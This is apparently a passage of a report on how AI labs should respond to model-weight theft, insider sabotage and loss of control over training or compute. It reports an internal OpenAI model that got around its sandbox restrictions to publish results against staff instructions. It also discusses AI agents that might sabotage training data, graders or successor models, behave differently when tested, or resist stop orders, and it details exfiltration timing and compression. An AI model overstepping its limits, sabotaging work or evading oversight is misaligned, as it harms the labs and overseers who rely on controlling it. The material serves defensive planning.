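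A confirmed theft can never return to Level 1. The lab can end the emergency shifts once the intruder is out, but it should keep the incident open and assign someone to watch for the stolen model.

### When the decision-maker is a suspect

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a chain of command for when the top decision-makers are unavailable. A lab also needs one for when a decision-maker may be responsible for the breach. Anyone whose account, computer or team is under investigation should automatically hand over authority, so that nobody has to accuse the head of security, for example, before someone else can take charge.

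The list of deputies should include people who report to different executives, since someone may be reluctant to investigate their own boss. If the chief executive is involved, a committee of the board takes over. Deputies need accounts and a way to communicate that don't depend on systems the suspect administers. Likewise, if a lab suspects one of its AI models, another model built from the same weights should not be the only one reading the logs.

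An insider could abuse this rule by planting evidence against a capable incident lead to get them removed. The lab can limit the harm by training several deputies to the same standard, so that the insider gains little by forcing a change of lead.

### Protecting people who raise false alarms

At Toyota, any worker on a production line could pull a cord to pause it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Amazon has copied the idea by letting customer support staff withdraw a product from sale when customers report defects. A lab could let any employee impose a one-hour pause on a job that touches a critical asset. Someone else would have to agree to extend the pause, so a malicious or mistaken employee could not hold up a training run for long.

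People will not use such a power if they expect to be punished for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend blameless reviews, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved, because staff are then more honest about what happened. They also note that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

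A lab could promise in writing that false alarms raised in good faith will not affect anyone's pay or promotion. It could also count the alarms, because a month with no reported Level 1 incidents at a lab with thousands of accounts would most likely mean that people had stopped reporting them.

### One suspicious login, hour by hour

Suppose a lab stores a two-terabyte model, and a service account (one used by a program, not a person) backs up the model's checkpoints every evening. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, the account logs in to the weight store from an engineer's computer.

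The analyst on duty has until 2.40 to declare Level 1. She finds no planned work that explains the login and declares it at 2.25. She copies the logs to a separate system and freezes the account. O'Brien and colleagues note that it can be better to let an attacker continue unaware while defenders learn who it is, but the analyst does not take that risk because the login is so close to the weights.

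The incident lead on call that night manages the team that owns the account, so he steps aside and a deputy from another department takes over. At 3.05 the engineer answers her phone and says she was asleep, which means somebody else has used her computer. The deputy declares Level 2 at 3.10, and staff disconnect the computer and replace the passwords.

They can stay at Level 2 only if storage records show that nobody opened the weights. The records for the 15 minutes before the analyst froze the account are missing. By 3.40 nobody has found another copy, so the deputy declares Level 3, blocks outgoing traffic from the store and pauses the training run that uses it.

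At 6.00 an engineer reads the counters on separate network equipment and finds that 40 gigabytes left the store before the analyst froze the account. This is 2% of the model's size, so the incident does not reach Level 4. But a thief who took the same amount every night would have the whole model in 50 nights, so the team checks two months of traffic. By midday it has found no similar transfers. If the counters had shown two terabytes, the deputy would have had five minutes to declare Level 4, and executives would have begun calling the government and other labs.

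After six hours, the lab still doesn't know what the intruder took. In Ortega's hypothetical case, the developer notifies the government at this point, but it already knows that someone has used its model to prepare an attack. Here the deputy asks an outside forensic firm to examine the evidence. In its preliminary report, the firm suggests that either an outsider was testing stolen access or an employee was running an unauthorised script. One investigator thinks the second is more likely, and the report includes her reasons. Meanwhile, lawyers check which legal deadlines apply.

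At 22.00 the storage manufacturer recovers a record from the hardware. It shows that the intruder listed the names of the weight files but opened only a folder of test results, which accounts for the 40 gigabytes. The forensic firm confirms the match. At 23.00 the deputy and a reviewer from another team lower the incident to Level 2, and training resumes at 23.40, after a 20-hour pause. The incident stays open until staff find out how the intruder got the passwords.

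The pause turned out to be unnecessary, and at $1 million a day it cost about $830,000. Nobody should blame the deputy, who had no way to know this at 3.40. Reviewers should ask whether Tier C was too broad. Blocking the traffic was enough to stop a theft, and pausing the run protected only against tampering with checkpoints. If the service account could read the store but not write to it, the lab could leave training running next time.

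## What should a lab do when its model weights may have been stolen?

When a lab suspects that someone is stealing its model weights, it should first stop data from leaving. The lab can interrupt a theft in progress, but it has little power over what the thief does with a complete copy. The time available to interrupt the theft ranges from minutes to months, depending on the size of the model and the speed of the outgoing connection.

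### Why a stolen model is worse than leaked data

A stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips, and the lab can apply later safety fixes only on its own machines. After an ordinary data leak, by contrast, a company can often make the stolen information less useful by resetting passwords or cancelling payment cards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the danger of stolen weights to that of an open-weight model, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A thief can train away the model's refusals and run it without the filters and account checks that surround a commercial model. The thief also faces none of the legal or commercial pressure that makes companies careful.

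Theft of the weights also makes the lab's public service less safe, because anyone who holds them can search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then try those inputs on the service.

### How long the copy takes

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, or 8 bits. The weights then total 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring them takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) a second, or 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit (10^6 bits) a second.

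| Total outgoing speed | Full model | Model compressed to a quarter of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column matters because a thief may accept a slightly worse model to finish the theft sooner. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a theft in which defenders have a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, so a thief who needs T days escapes notice with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were 5%, an invented figure, a thief who needs 93 days would succeed less than 1% of the time, and one who needs 23 days would succeed about 30% of the time.

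The speed in the table is the total across all routes out of the lab, so ten machines that each send at 1 gigabit a second would finish the transfer in 13 minutes.

In July 2026, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the decisive alert to stop its first test runs. A thief sending data at 1 gigabit a second would have finished copying this model more than three hours before that. At 1 megabit a second, the thief would have copied 0.25% of it. But almost eight weeks had passed between the agents' first message and the first security incident, long enough to copy 58% of the model even at the slower speed.

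### What a bandwidth cap buys, and what it costs

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave the enclave that holds the model weights. Unlike monitoring, a limit slows a theft even when nobody has noticed it. Their draft gives no figure for the limit and lists this as an open question.

A lab could calculate a cap on outbound data by dividing the size of the smallest file worth stealing by the longest time an intruder might go unnoticed. If the trillion-byte model is compressed to a quarter of its size and the intruder goes unnoticed for 60 days, the cap is about 0.4 megabits a second, or 4 gigabytes a day. That is several thousand books' worth of text, far more than the lab's researchers could read, but not much for a lab where thousands of AI agents run experiments and exchange results.

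Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a cap, but each has a drawback. The lab could remove a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, but then any system that checks the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would have to run inside. It could send out only summaries, which would slow researchers who need the raw results. The protected model could also plan an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out, though they would probably do it less well. Or the lab could move data-heavy work into the enclave, but only tested and signed software may run there, so even a small change to an experiment would take longer.

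A tight cap is even harder to keep while serving customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap loose enough for that traffic would be about 240 times the one calculated above, and would let a thief who controlled the whole channel take the model in a day. The lab would probably notice, because the thief would have to displace customers' answers.

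Text compresses much better than model weights, so a lab could compress its model's answers before sending them and lower the limit on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a theft that would otherwise take one day would then take five to 20, depending on the kind of text and whether the model may reword its answers. A more extreme method, in which a large model answers a small model's yes-or-no questions, might extend that to 250 days, but it fails too often to use.

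Ryan Greenblatt argued for limits on outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in February 2024. He estimated about a 25% chance that the limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that serious work on them would provide a useful line of defence, but noted that he was not a security expert. Anthropic has since adopted such limits, as Rinberg and colleagues note. The limits cannot stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

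### The first hours

*Preserving the logs* should take seconds. If a lab continuously copies its logs to a separate system, staff only have to suspend automatic deletion. If staff would have to gather the logs by hand, they should cut the connection first, because an attacker copying at 1 gigabit a second gets another 0.75% of the model every minute.

The lab should block every outbound path, including backup links and staff remote access, because the alert may have revealed only one of several routes. If the public service runs on the machines that hold the weights, it has to go offline too. Staff should leave those machines switched on, because turning them off erases evidence in memory. Guards should stop anyone from taking storage devices out of the building.

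The lab should next change its passwords and encryption keys, but only after closing the intruder's connection, because changing passwords while it is open would warn the intruder to hurry. Staff should issue the new passwords from a machine that the intruder cannot have touched. New encryption keys protect the copies the lab still has, but the old key will still open any files the intruder has taken. If those files were encrypted, investigators urgently need to find out whether the old key leaked too.

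*Isolating the enclave* cuts its links to the lab's other networks, including the management systems that control power, firmware and job scheduling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a breach of those systems can spread across a whole cluster, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates containment decisions. Some jobs inside the enclave may be able to continue, which would make isolation cheaper than a full shutdown.

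To *establish what left the network*, investigators compare storage records with network counters, as in the example of the suspicious login. They have to examine every checkpoint as well as the finished model, and add up the outgoing data over the whole period the intruder may have been present.

A thief who compressed the weights may have taken the whole model while transferring much less data than its full size. For a one-terabyte model, an unexplained 250 gigabytes could be a complete compressed copy. A lab using the illustrative ladder should therefore base its Level 4 trigger for theft on the compressed size.

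### What a thief can do with part of a model

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, so a copy with half of them missing is unlikely to produce anything useful. A thief with 95% of the model and plenty of computing power might be able to train replacements for the rest. Even a small fragment can reveal how the model is built. There is little public evidence on how much of a frontier model a thief would need to get it working, so a lab should treat a nearly complete copy as a complete one.

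Some valuable files are small. An adapter, a set of extra weights that specialises a model for a particular task, may be only 100 megabytes. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that an attacker could copy out an adapter of this size in 2.4 hours if outgoing data were limited to 1 gigabyte a day. The adapter would be of little use without the underlying model, but that model may be free to download.

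A thief may also keep the pieces of the model already copied and come back for more. Greenblatt suggests regularly reordering a model's internal parts in ways that do not change its answers, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together without extra work. A lab that has interrupted a theft should reorder the model this way before it reconnects anything.

### Whether to watch the intruder first

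The argument for watching is that a skilled intruder may have several ways in. In August 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers were trying to gain long-term access to critical networks. If a lab closes the one route it has found, a group like that may switch to another. Watching quietly for a few days could reveal the other routes.

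The faster the lab's connection, the more it risks by waiting. At 1 gigabit a second, an intruder could copy 45% of the trillion-byte model in an hour while the lab watches. Under a cap of 1 megabit a second, the intruder could copy only about 1% in a day. Watching therefore makes sense only if the intruder cannot reach the weights or if a cap limits the loss, and even then the incident lead should set a time limit. Otherwise the lab should cut access to the weights at once.

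A lab may be able to cut an intruder off from the weights without revealing what it knows, for example by staging a network fault, and keep watching the intruder on less valuable systems. Once staff have found all the stolen accounts and compromised machines, they can shut the intruder out of everything at the same time. However, the intruder may see through the ruse and start destroying evidence.

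### After a complete theft

Once the thief has a full copy, the lab has to help others prepare. Other labs need the technical signs of the intrusion, because the same group may already be inside their networks. Governments need to know what the model can do, whether or not the law requires the lab to report the theft. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance among all AI security projects, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no company can provide for itself.

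The lab's safety tests are the best guide to the harm the stolen model could do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the lab can run its own copy on widely used programs and report any flaws to the maintainers before the thief finds them. If the model gives dangerous help with biology, the lab should warn health agencies and companies that make DNA to order. The lab should start this work while the theft is only probable, because a state or company that already runs large models might have the copy working within days.

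The intruder may also return for the next model. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes government-backed pilot data centres that could also, in an emergency, house models found to be critical only after training. Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Until one exists, a lab that fears such an attacker may have to take its best model offline.

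Legal action can punish a thief but cannot retrieve the copy. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), but prosecutors can rarely bring hackers who work for a foreign government to trial. A court might order a hosting company within its jurisdiction to stop running a stolen model, if the lab can prove that the model is its own.

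### Copying a model through its public interface

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also do it without permission by sending millions of questions to a lab's public service and training on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, calls this adversarial distillation. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the result depends partly on how many answers the rival collects and how much computing power it has, and that the rival's model may reproduce the original's abilities without its safety measures.

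In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where their requests came from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had already attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six.

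Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. When the White House made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Some dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. This looks like careless drafting, and Anthropic's account supports the broader claim. Anthropic reports, for example, that details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

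A bandwidth cap does almost nothing against distillation, because the training data is small and leaves the lab as ordinary answers to customers. If each token takes two bytes, as Rinberg and colleagues assume, five billion tokens come to 10 gigabytes, or 1% of the size of a one-terabyte model.

Cutting access also works less well against a copier than against an intruder. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced banned ones, and the agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a lab blocks one. Each further exchange gives the copier only a little more, so a lab can watch for longer. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

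The agencies therefore recommend a quieter response. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a lab can limit the depth of reasoning in its answers to suspected copiers, vary the style of those answers, or switch the copiers to a weaker model without telling them. It should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to the model, presumably so that they don't mistake the altered answers for its normal behaviour.

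Secretly giving worse answers to suspicious accounts could harm honest customers. The warning signs include round-the-clock use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits, but a business that runs AI agents all night might show both. A lab should have stronger evidence before it does this to a paying customer.

Governments may also need to respond to distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that detection is unlikely to change copiers' incentives without credible enforcement. Writers at Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry China's labs.

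A lab should usually treat distillation as abuse of its service, separately from the incident ladder, because the person copying the model has not broken into any system that holds the weights. This changes if someone uses the accounts to get something customers are not supposed to have, such as answers from an unreleased model. Thiergart and colleagues count the outputs of the most sensitive models among a lab's critical assets, partly because a rival could use those outputs for distillation. On that view, a leak of such outputs would be a Level 3 incident even if nobody stole the weights.

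## What should a lab do when an insider may be sabotaging its work?

Sabotage of a model looks like an ordinary bug, whereas stealing model weights requires a data transfer that someone may notice. A lab should therefore contain and repair the damage before it knows whether it was deliberate, and leave the question of blame to a small confidential inquiry.

### Why sabotage is hard to grade

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists what a rogue person or model could tamper with: the artificial data a model learns from, its practice environments, its safety tests, the training code, and the AI systems that grade its answers. The harm could compound over time. A saboteur could also damage equipment, though such damage is usually easier to notice.

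Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. Chips fail, data files contain duplicates, and a small change to the code can make a model slightly worse for weeks before anyone notices. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has 1,000 unexplained faults a year and one of them is sabotage. A warning sign that appears in 90% of sabotage cases and 5% of honest faults would flag about 50 honest faults, so a flagged fault would have less than a 2% chance of being sabotage. A second, equally reliable and independent sign would raise the chance to about 25%, and a third sign would raise it to about 85%. Real signs are rarely independent, because the same careless engineer may skip a review, leave a change undocumented and work at odd hours.

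The early incident levels are therefore hard to apply. In the illustrative ladder, sabotage reaches Level 3 when someone changes training code, data or a checkpoint without permission, but a saboteur often has permission, and a colleague may have approved the change. A lab could add a trigger that does not depend on intent. It would declare Level 1 when a change has an effect its description does not mention, and Level 3 if the change has reached a major run and neither its author nor an independent engineer can explain the effect within a day. Engineers are routinely asked about bugs in their code, so the question would not alert the author to an investigation.

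### What Google's controls missed

One of the best-documented insider cases at an AI company is Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which he joined as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputer software to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, without telling Google about either.

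According to the US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, Google had guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and a system that logged certain data transfers. These did not stop the uploads. Google learned of Ding's company in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, when it heard that he had appeared as the company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff then checked camera recordings and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Apparently nobody had looked for this evidence earlier.

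A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing. On 21 October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

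The judge's August ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If a disorganised thief could keep stealing for a year, a careful saboteur who moves no data would probably be harder to find. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer argued thousands of employees could read the documents. Ding was convicted despite that argument, but an access list that long would do little to help an investigator because it rules out almost nobody.

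Google's systems did detect another employee, Samaneh Ghandali, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. The US Department of Justice alleges that she then signed a false statement denying that she had shared confidential information, and that she and her co-defendants destroyed files. If the allegations are true, they show why a lab should secure evidence before it confronts anyone.

Labs have also gone to court over departing staff. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. Both suits concern copying rather than damage to xAI's work.

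The best-known case of sabotage happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied online claims that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Most of what outsiders know comes from ByteDance, but the case suggests that even a junior employee may have enough access to disrupt training.

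### Vetting staff and requiring two people

The SL5 draft would limit what any one insider can do. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the most sensitive weights. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The lab would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The table shows some of the conditions, which become stricter with each level.

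| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement, notice of monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and acceptance of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring of their work on sensitive systems, and restrictions after they leave |

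Ding's outside roles would probably have broken the SenL-3 rules. He might still have hidden them, but Google would have had grounds to act on the first rumour. A check at hiring would probably have missed him, because prosecutors say he began stealing three years after he joined.

The draft's two-person rule covers sensitive commands as well as entry to the most protected rooms. Two authorised people must approve critical operations on the protected models, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian if the operation involves weights. A lab could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers. NIST, whose security controls the draft adapts, advises rotating these duties to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. A lab should therefore let one person stop a job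 but require two to start or change it.

The two-person rule protects weights better than it protects research. A saboteur may only need to alter a data file, and a second person who approves dozens of changes a day can easily miss one that looks like a mistake.

Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is as close to government clearances as a private company can feasibly get, but they leave open whether private vetting is enough. A company cannot search a government's intelligence files for an applicant's name. Thiergart and colleagues suggest labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority. They also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices, or how far a lab can monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

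### A small, quiet inquiry

Investigators should start with what went wrong and work out who could have caused it. If they start with a disliked colleague, they may see ordinary mistakes as evidence of guilt. At first, the inquiry needs only an incident lead, a lawyer, someone from human resources and two engineers from outside the affected team. One of them should keep a list of everyone who knows about the inquiry.

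The SL5 draft quotes NIST's observation that some insider crimes follow long periods of discontent or conflict at work. Personnel records can therefore help investigators decide where to look, but many unhappy employees never harm their employer, so a lab should not open an inquiry based on these records alone.

Investigators first *preserve the evidence*. They copy the history of code changes, job records, access logs and relevant messages to a system the suspect cannot administer. They also suspend automatic deletion of old checkpoints, which the lab will need if it has to roll back. They record a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so they can show later that the evidence is intact.

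*Limiting access quietly* is harder, because if only the suspect loses access, they will realise why. The lab can instead tighten a rule for everyone, for example by requiring a reviewer from another team to approve every change to a major run. This slows honest engineers a little but gives a saboteur far less opportunity. The lab should choose a rule it could defend on its merits, since employees who discover that an explanation was false will be slower to trust the next one.

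### When secrecy has to end

A lab can usually investigate sabotage quietly for longer than it could watch someone trying to steal model weights. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day and has a 20% chance of being corrupted. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, pausing wastes $1 million a day. Continuing wastes $200,000 a day on average, because the lab loses the work only if the run is corrupted. Wasted computing therefore does not justify a pause unless the lab has other useful work for the machines.

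The lab should stop investigating in secret and contain the threat before it suffers damage it cannot undo. That means acting if the suspect can reach the last sound checkpoints or the monitoring systems, if harmful changes continue despite the new limits, or before the lab releases a model that may have been sabotaged or uses it to train or supervise another. Staff then revoke the suspect's access, secure work devices and pause the affected jobs. In other cases, the incident lead should set a date for the secrecy to end, perhaps a week away, and extend it only with approval from someone outside the inquiry.

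### Checking the run and rolling it back

The integrity check has to establish which parts of the model's history the lab can still trust. The lab first compares each checkpoint's fingerprint with the one recorded when training produced it. A mismatch shows that the file has changed since then, but matching fingerprints do not show that the training itself was sound.

To test that, engineers start from an earlier checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training on clean machines with the recorded code and data, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. The checkpoints may differ slightly even if nobody tampered with the original run, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Engineers therefore need several untampered repeats to learn how much variation is normal, and the effect of subtle tampering could still fall within that range.

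Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original. Suppose the run lasted 60 days and the lab saved a checkpoint every 12 hours, which gives 120 intervals. If a harmful change stayed in place once made, engineers could rerun the middle interval and halve the search each time, finding where the change began in seven reruns, or 3.5 days of computing. If the interference came and went, they would have to sample intervals at random. With 10% of the intervals affected, 22 samples would catch at least one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9^22) and take 11 days of computing.

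Repeating the training also reproduces any fault in the recorded code or data, so the lab has to *rebuild from trusted code*. Engineers go back to a version from before the suspect had access, re-examine every later change the suspect made or approved, and compile the software on clean machines. They check the training data against its original sources. They also repeat the safety tests with questions and graders that the suspect could not alter. Good results are weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor may stay inactive until a particular input triggers it.

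| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone altered only a test or its grader | Restore the test and repeat it |
| The damage began at a known point and an earlier checkpoint is sound | Roll back to that checkpoint and train again |
| Nobody can date the damage, or it was in the data from the start | Discard the run |
| Other models learned from the affected model's answers | Check those models too |

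If a training run costs $1 million a day, going back from day 60 to day 40 costs $20 million, and discarding the run costs $60 million. This gives managers a strong incentive to believe that the damage began late. Someone not responsible for the schedule should therefore approve the choice of checkpoint, and investigators should not assume without further evidence that the first harmful change they find was the first one made.

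### Fairness to staff

A secret inquiry is unfair to the person under suspicion, who cannot offer an innocent explanation. The lab can reduce the unfairness by keeping the secret phase short and interviewing the person before it reaches any finding. If it has to suspend someone, it should keep paying them. The people who investigate should not decide the punishment. If they clear the suspect, the lab should restore the person's access and tell everyone on the inquiry's list.

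Employment and privacy law may restrict covert monitoring or dismissal, and the rules vary by country and by American state. A lab cannot resolve these legal questions during an emergency, so its lawyers should approve the monitoring in advance for each office, and the lab should tell employees in general terms what it covers. The lab can keep the exact alarms confidential. It can also give regulators the details of its insider safeguards in a confidential annex, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends.

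Whistleblowers may look like malicious insiders because they collect documents and talk to outsiders. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Contact with a regulator should never trigger an inquiry, and if a suspect has recently raised a safety concern, someone outside management should review the case. A saboteur could file a complaint as cover, but the technical check can continue while the reviewer examines how the lab has treated the employee.

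Foreign governments recruit and pressure people abroad, so a lab cannot ignore the danger, but it also risks suspecting foreign staff unfairly. Rules on reporting foreign contacts burden immigrants most, and the Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. In Ding's case, the judge found no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A lab should base suspicion on access and conduct, apply the same thresholds to everyone, and check whether its inquiries fall disproportionately on one nationality. Employees threatened by a foreign government are also more likely to ask for help if they won't lose their jobs for doing so.

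### When the insider is an AI agent

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked studying how AI systems might attack their own host infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness among AI security projects. Much of the response to a human saboteur also applies when the saboteur is a model, but there are four important differences.

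A lab may run many copies of one model. If one copy sabotages its work because of something in the weights, the others could do the same in similar circumstances. Limiting one agent's access is then not enough, so responders need to find all the copies and any models derived from the same weights. The two-person rule also loses much of its value if two copies of one model approve each other's work. At least one approval should come from a human or from a model with a separate training history.

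Agents also work fast. A thousand agents that each make one change an hour make 24,000 changes a day, enough to occupy 480 reviewers who each check 50 a day. At that rate, a quiet inquiry that lasts a week would leave 168,000 changes to re-examine. The lab should usually pause the agents before investigating, which is easier to justify than suspending a person because an agent has no job or reputation to lose. Halting an entire training run is a bigger decision.

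*Interviews* with a model are of little use, because its explanation for a change is another output of the system under suspicion. But investigators can, as they cannot with a person, put fresh copies of the model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often the behaviour recurs. A low count is weaker evidence than a high one, since the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. To look for signs of motive in an employee, the lab would check their vetting and past security violations. For a model, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests looking at its record of misbehaviour and at tests that give it a staged chance to misbehave.

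Finally, an agent may have *influenced its successors* by writing their training data, grading their answers or changing their training code. Shutting down the agent would leave that influence in place. A lab should record which model produced or graded each set of training data, so it can trace the affected models and retrain them from a point before the agent contributed. Without such a record, it may have to discard every later model that could have learned from the agent.

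## What should a lab do when it loses control of training or compute?

A lab that may have lost control of a training run or its machines should stop the work without waiting to learn the cause, and should require much stronger evidence to restart than to stop. An unnecessary halt costs money, but the lab can recover from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their most advanced work in 2026, which provides some public evidence of how such halts go in practice.

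### Three ways to lose control

An outsider or insider may take over the lab's compute, a run nobody can account for may continue, or the lab's own AI agents may exceed what anyone authorised. The table lists suggested evidence to justify Level 4 in the illustrative ladder.

| Case | Early sign | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence for Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider or insider directs the compute | Jobs or administrator accounts that no researcher recognises | A colleague used a shared account | Cancelled jobs or accounts come back, or staff can no longer log in to the system that controls the machines |
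| A run continues that nobody can account for | Busy machines with no owner on record | Someone forgot an old experiment | The run survives a stop order, or starts again elsewhere after one |
| AI agents exceed their authority | An agent reaches a system that its task does not require | The instructions were unclear | The agents keep working after a stop order, or reverse it |

In all three cases, the best test is to order the activity to stop and see whether it does. If it stops and doesn't restart, the incident usually belongs at Level 3 or below, however strange it looked. Staff should check the result on equipment the suspect cannot alter, such as meters that measure the machines' power draw, because an intruder who controls the scheduling software could make it falsely report that a job has ended.

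Most unexplained runs will be forgotten experiments. When a lab finds one, it could ask everyone with access whether the run is theirs, and stop it if nobody claims it within 30 minutes. At worst, a researcher loses a few hours of work.

Agents may receive unclear instructions, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that staff had told to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on told participants to post to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way around its sandbox restrictions before it published. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

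### RAND's finding on missing thresholds

The ladder's Level 4 triggers are illustrative because no agreed ones exist. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consistent approach to escalation in the safety frameworks that AI companies had published.

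Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues also warn that firewalls and malware detection may not contain an AI system, especially if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures.

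The study came out a year before the Hugging Face breach. Since then, OpenAI has adopted its own threshold, the 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and that the company aims to issue it within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. The rule also covers only when to pause a run, not when an incident becomes an emergency for anyone outside the company.

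### Gruetzemacher's framework

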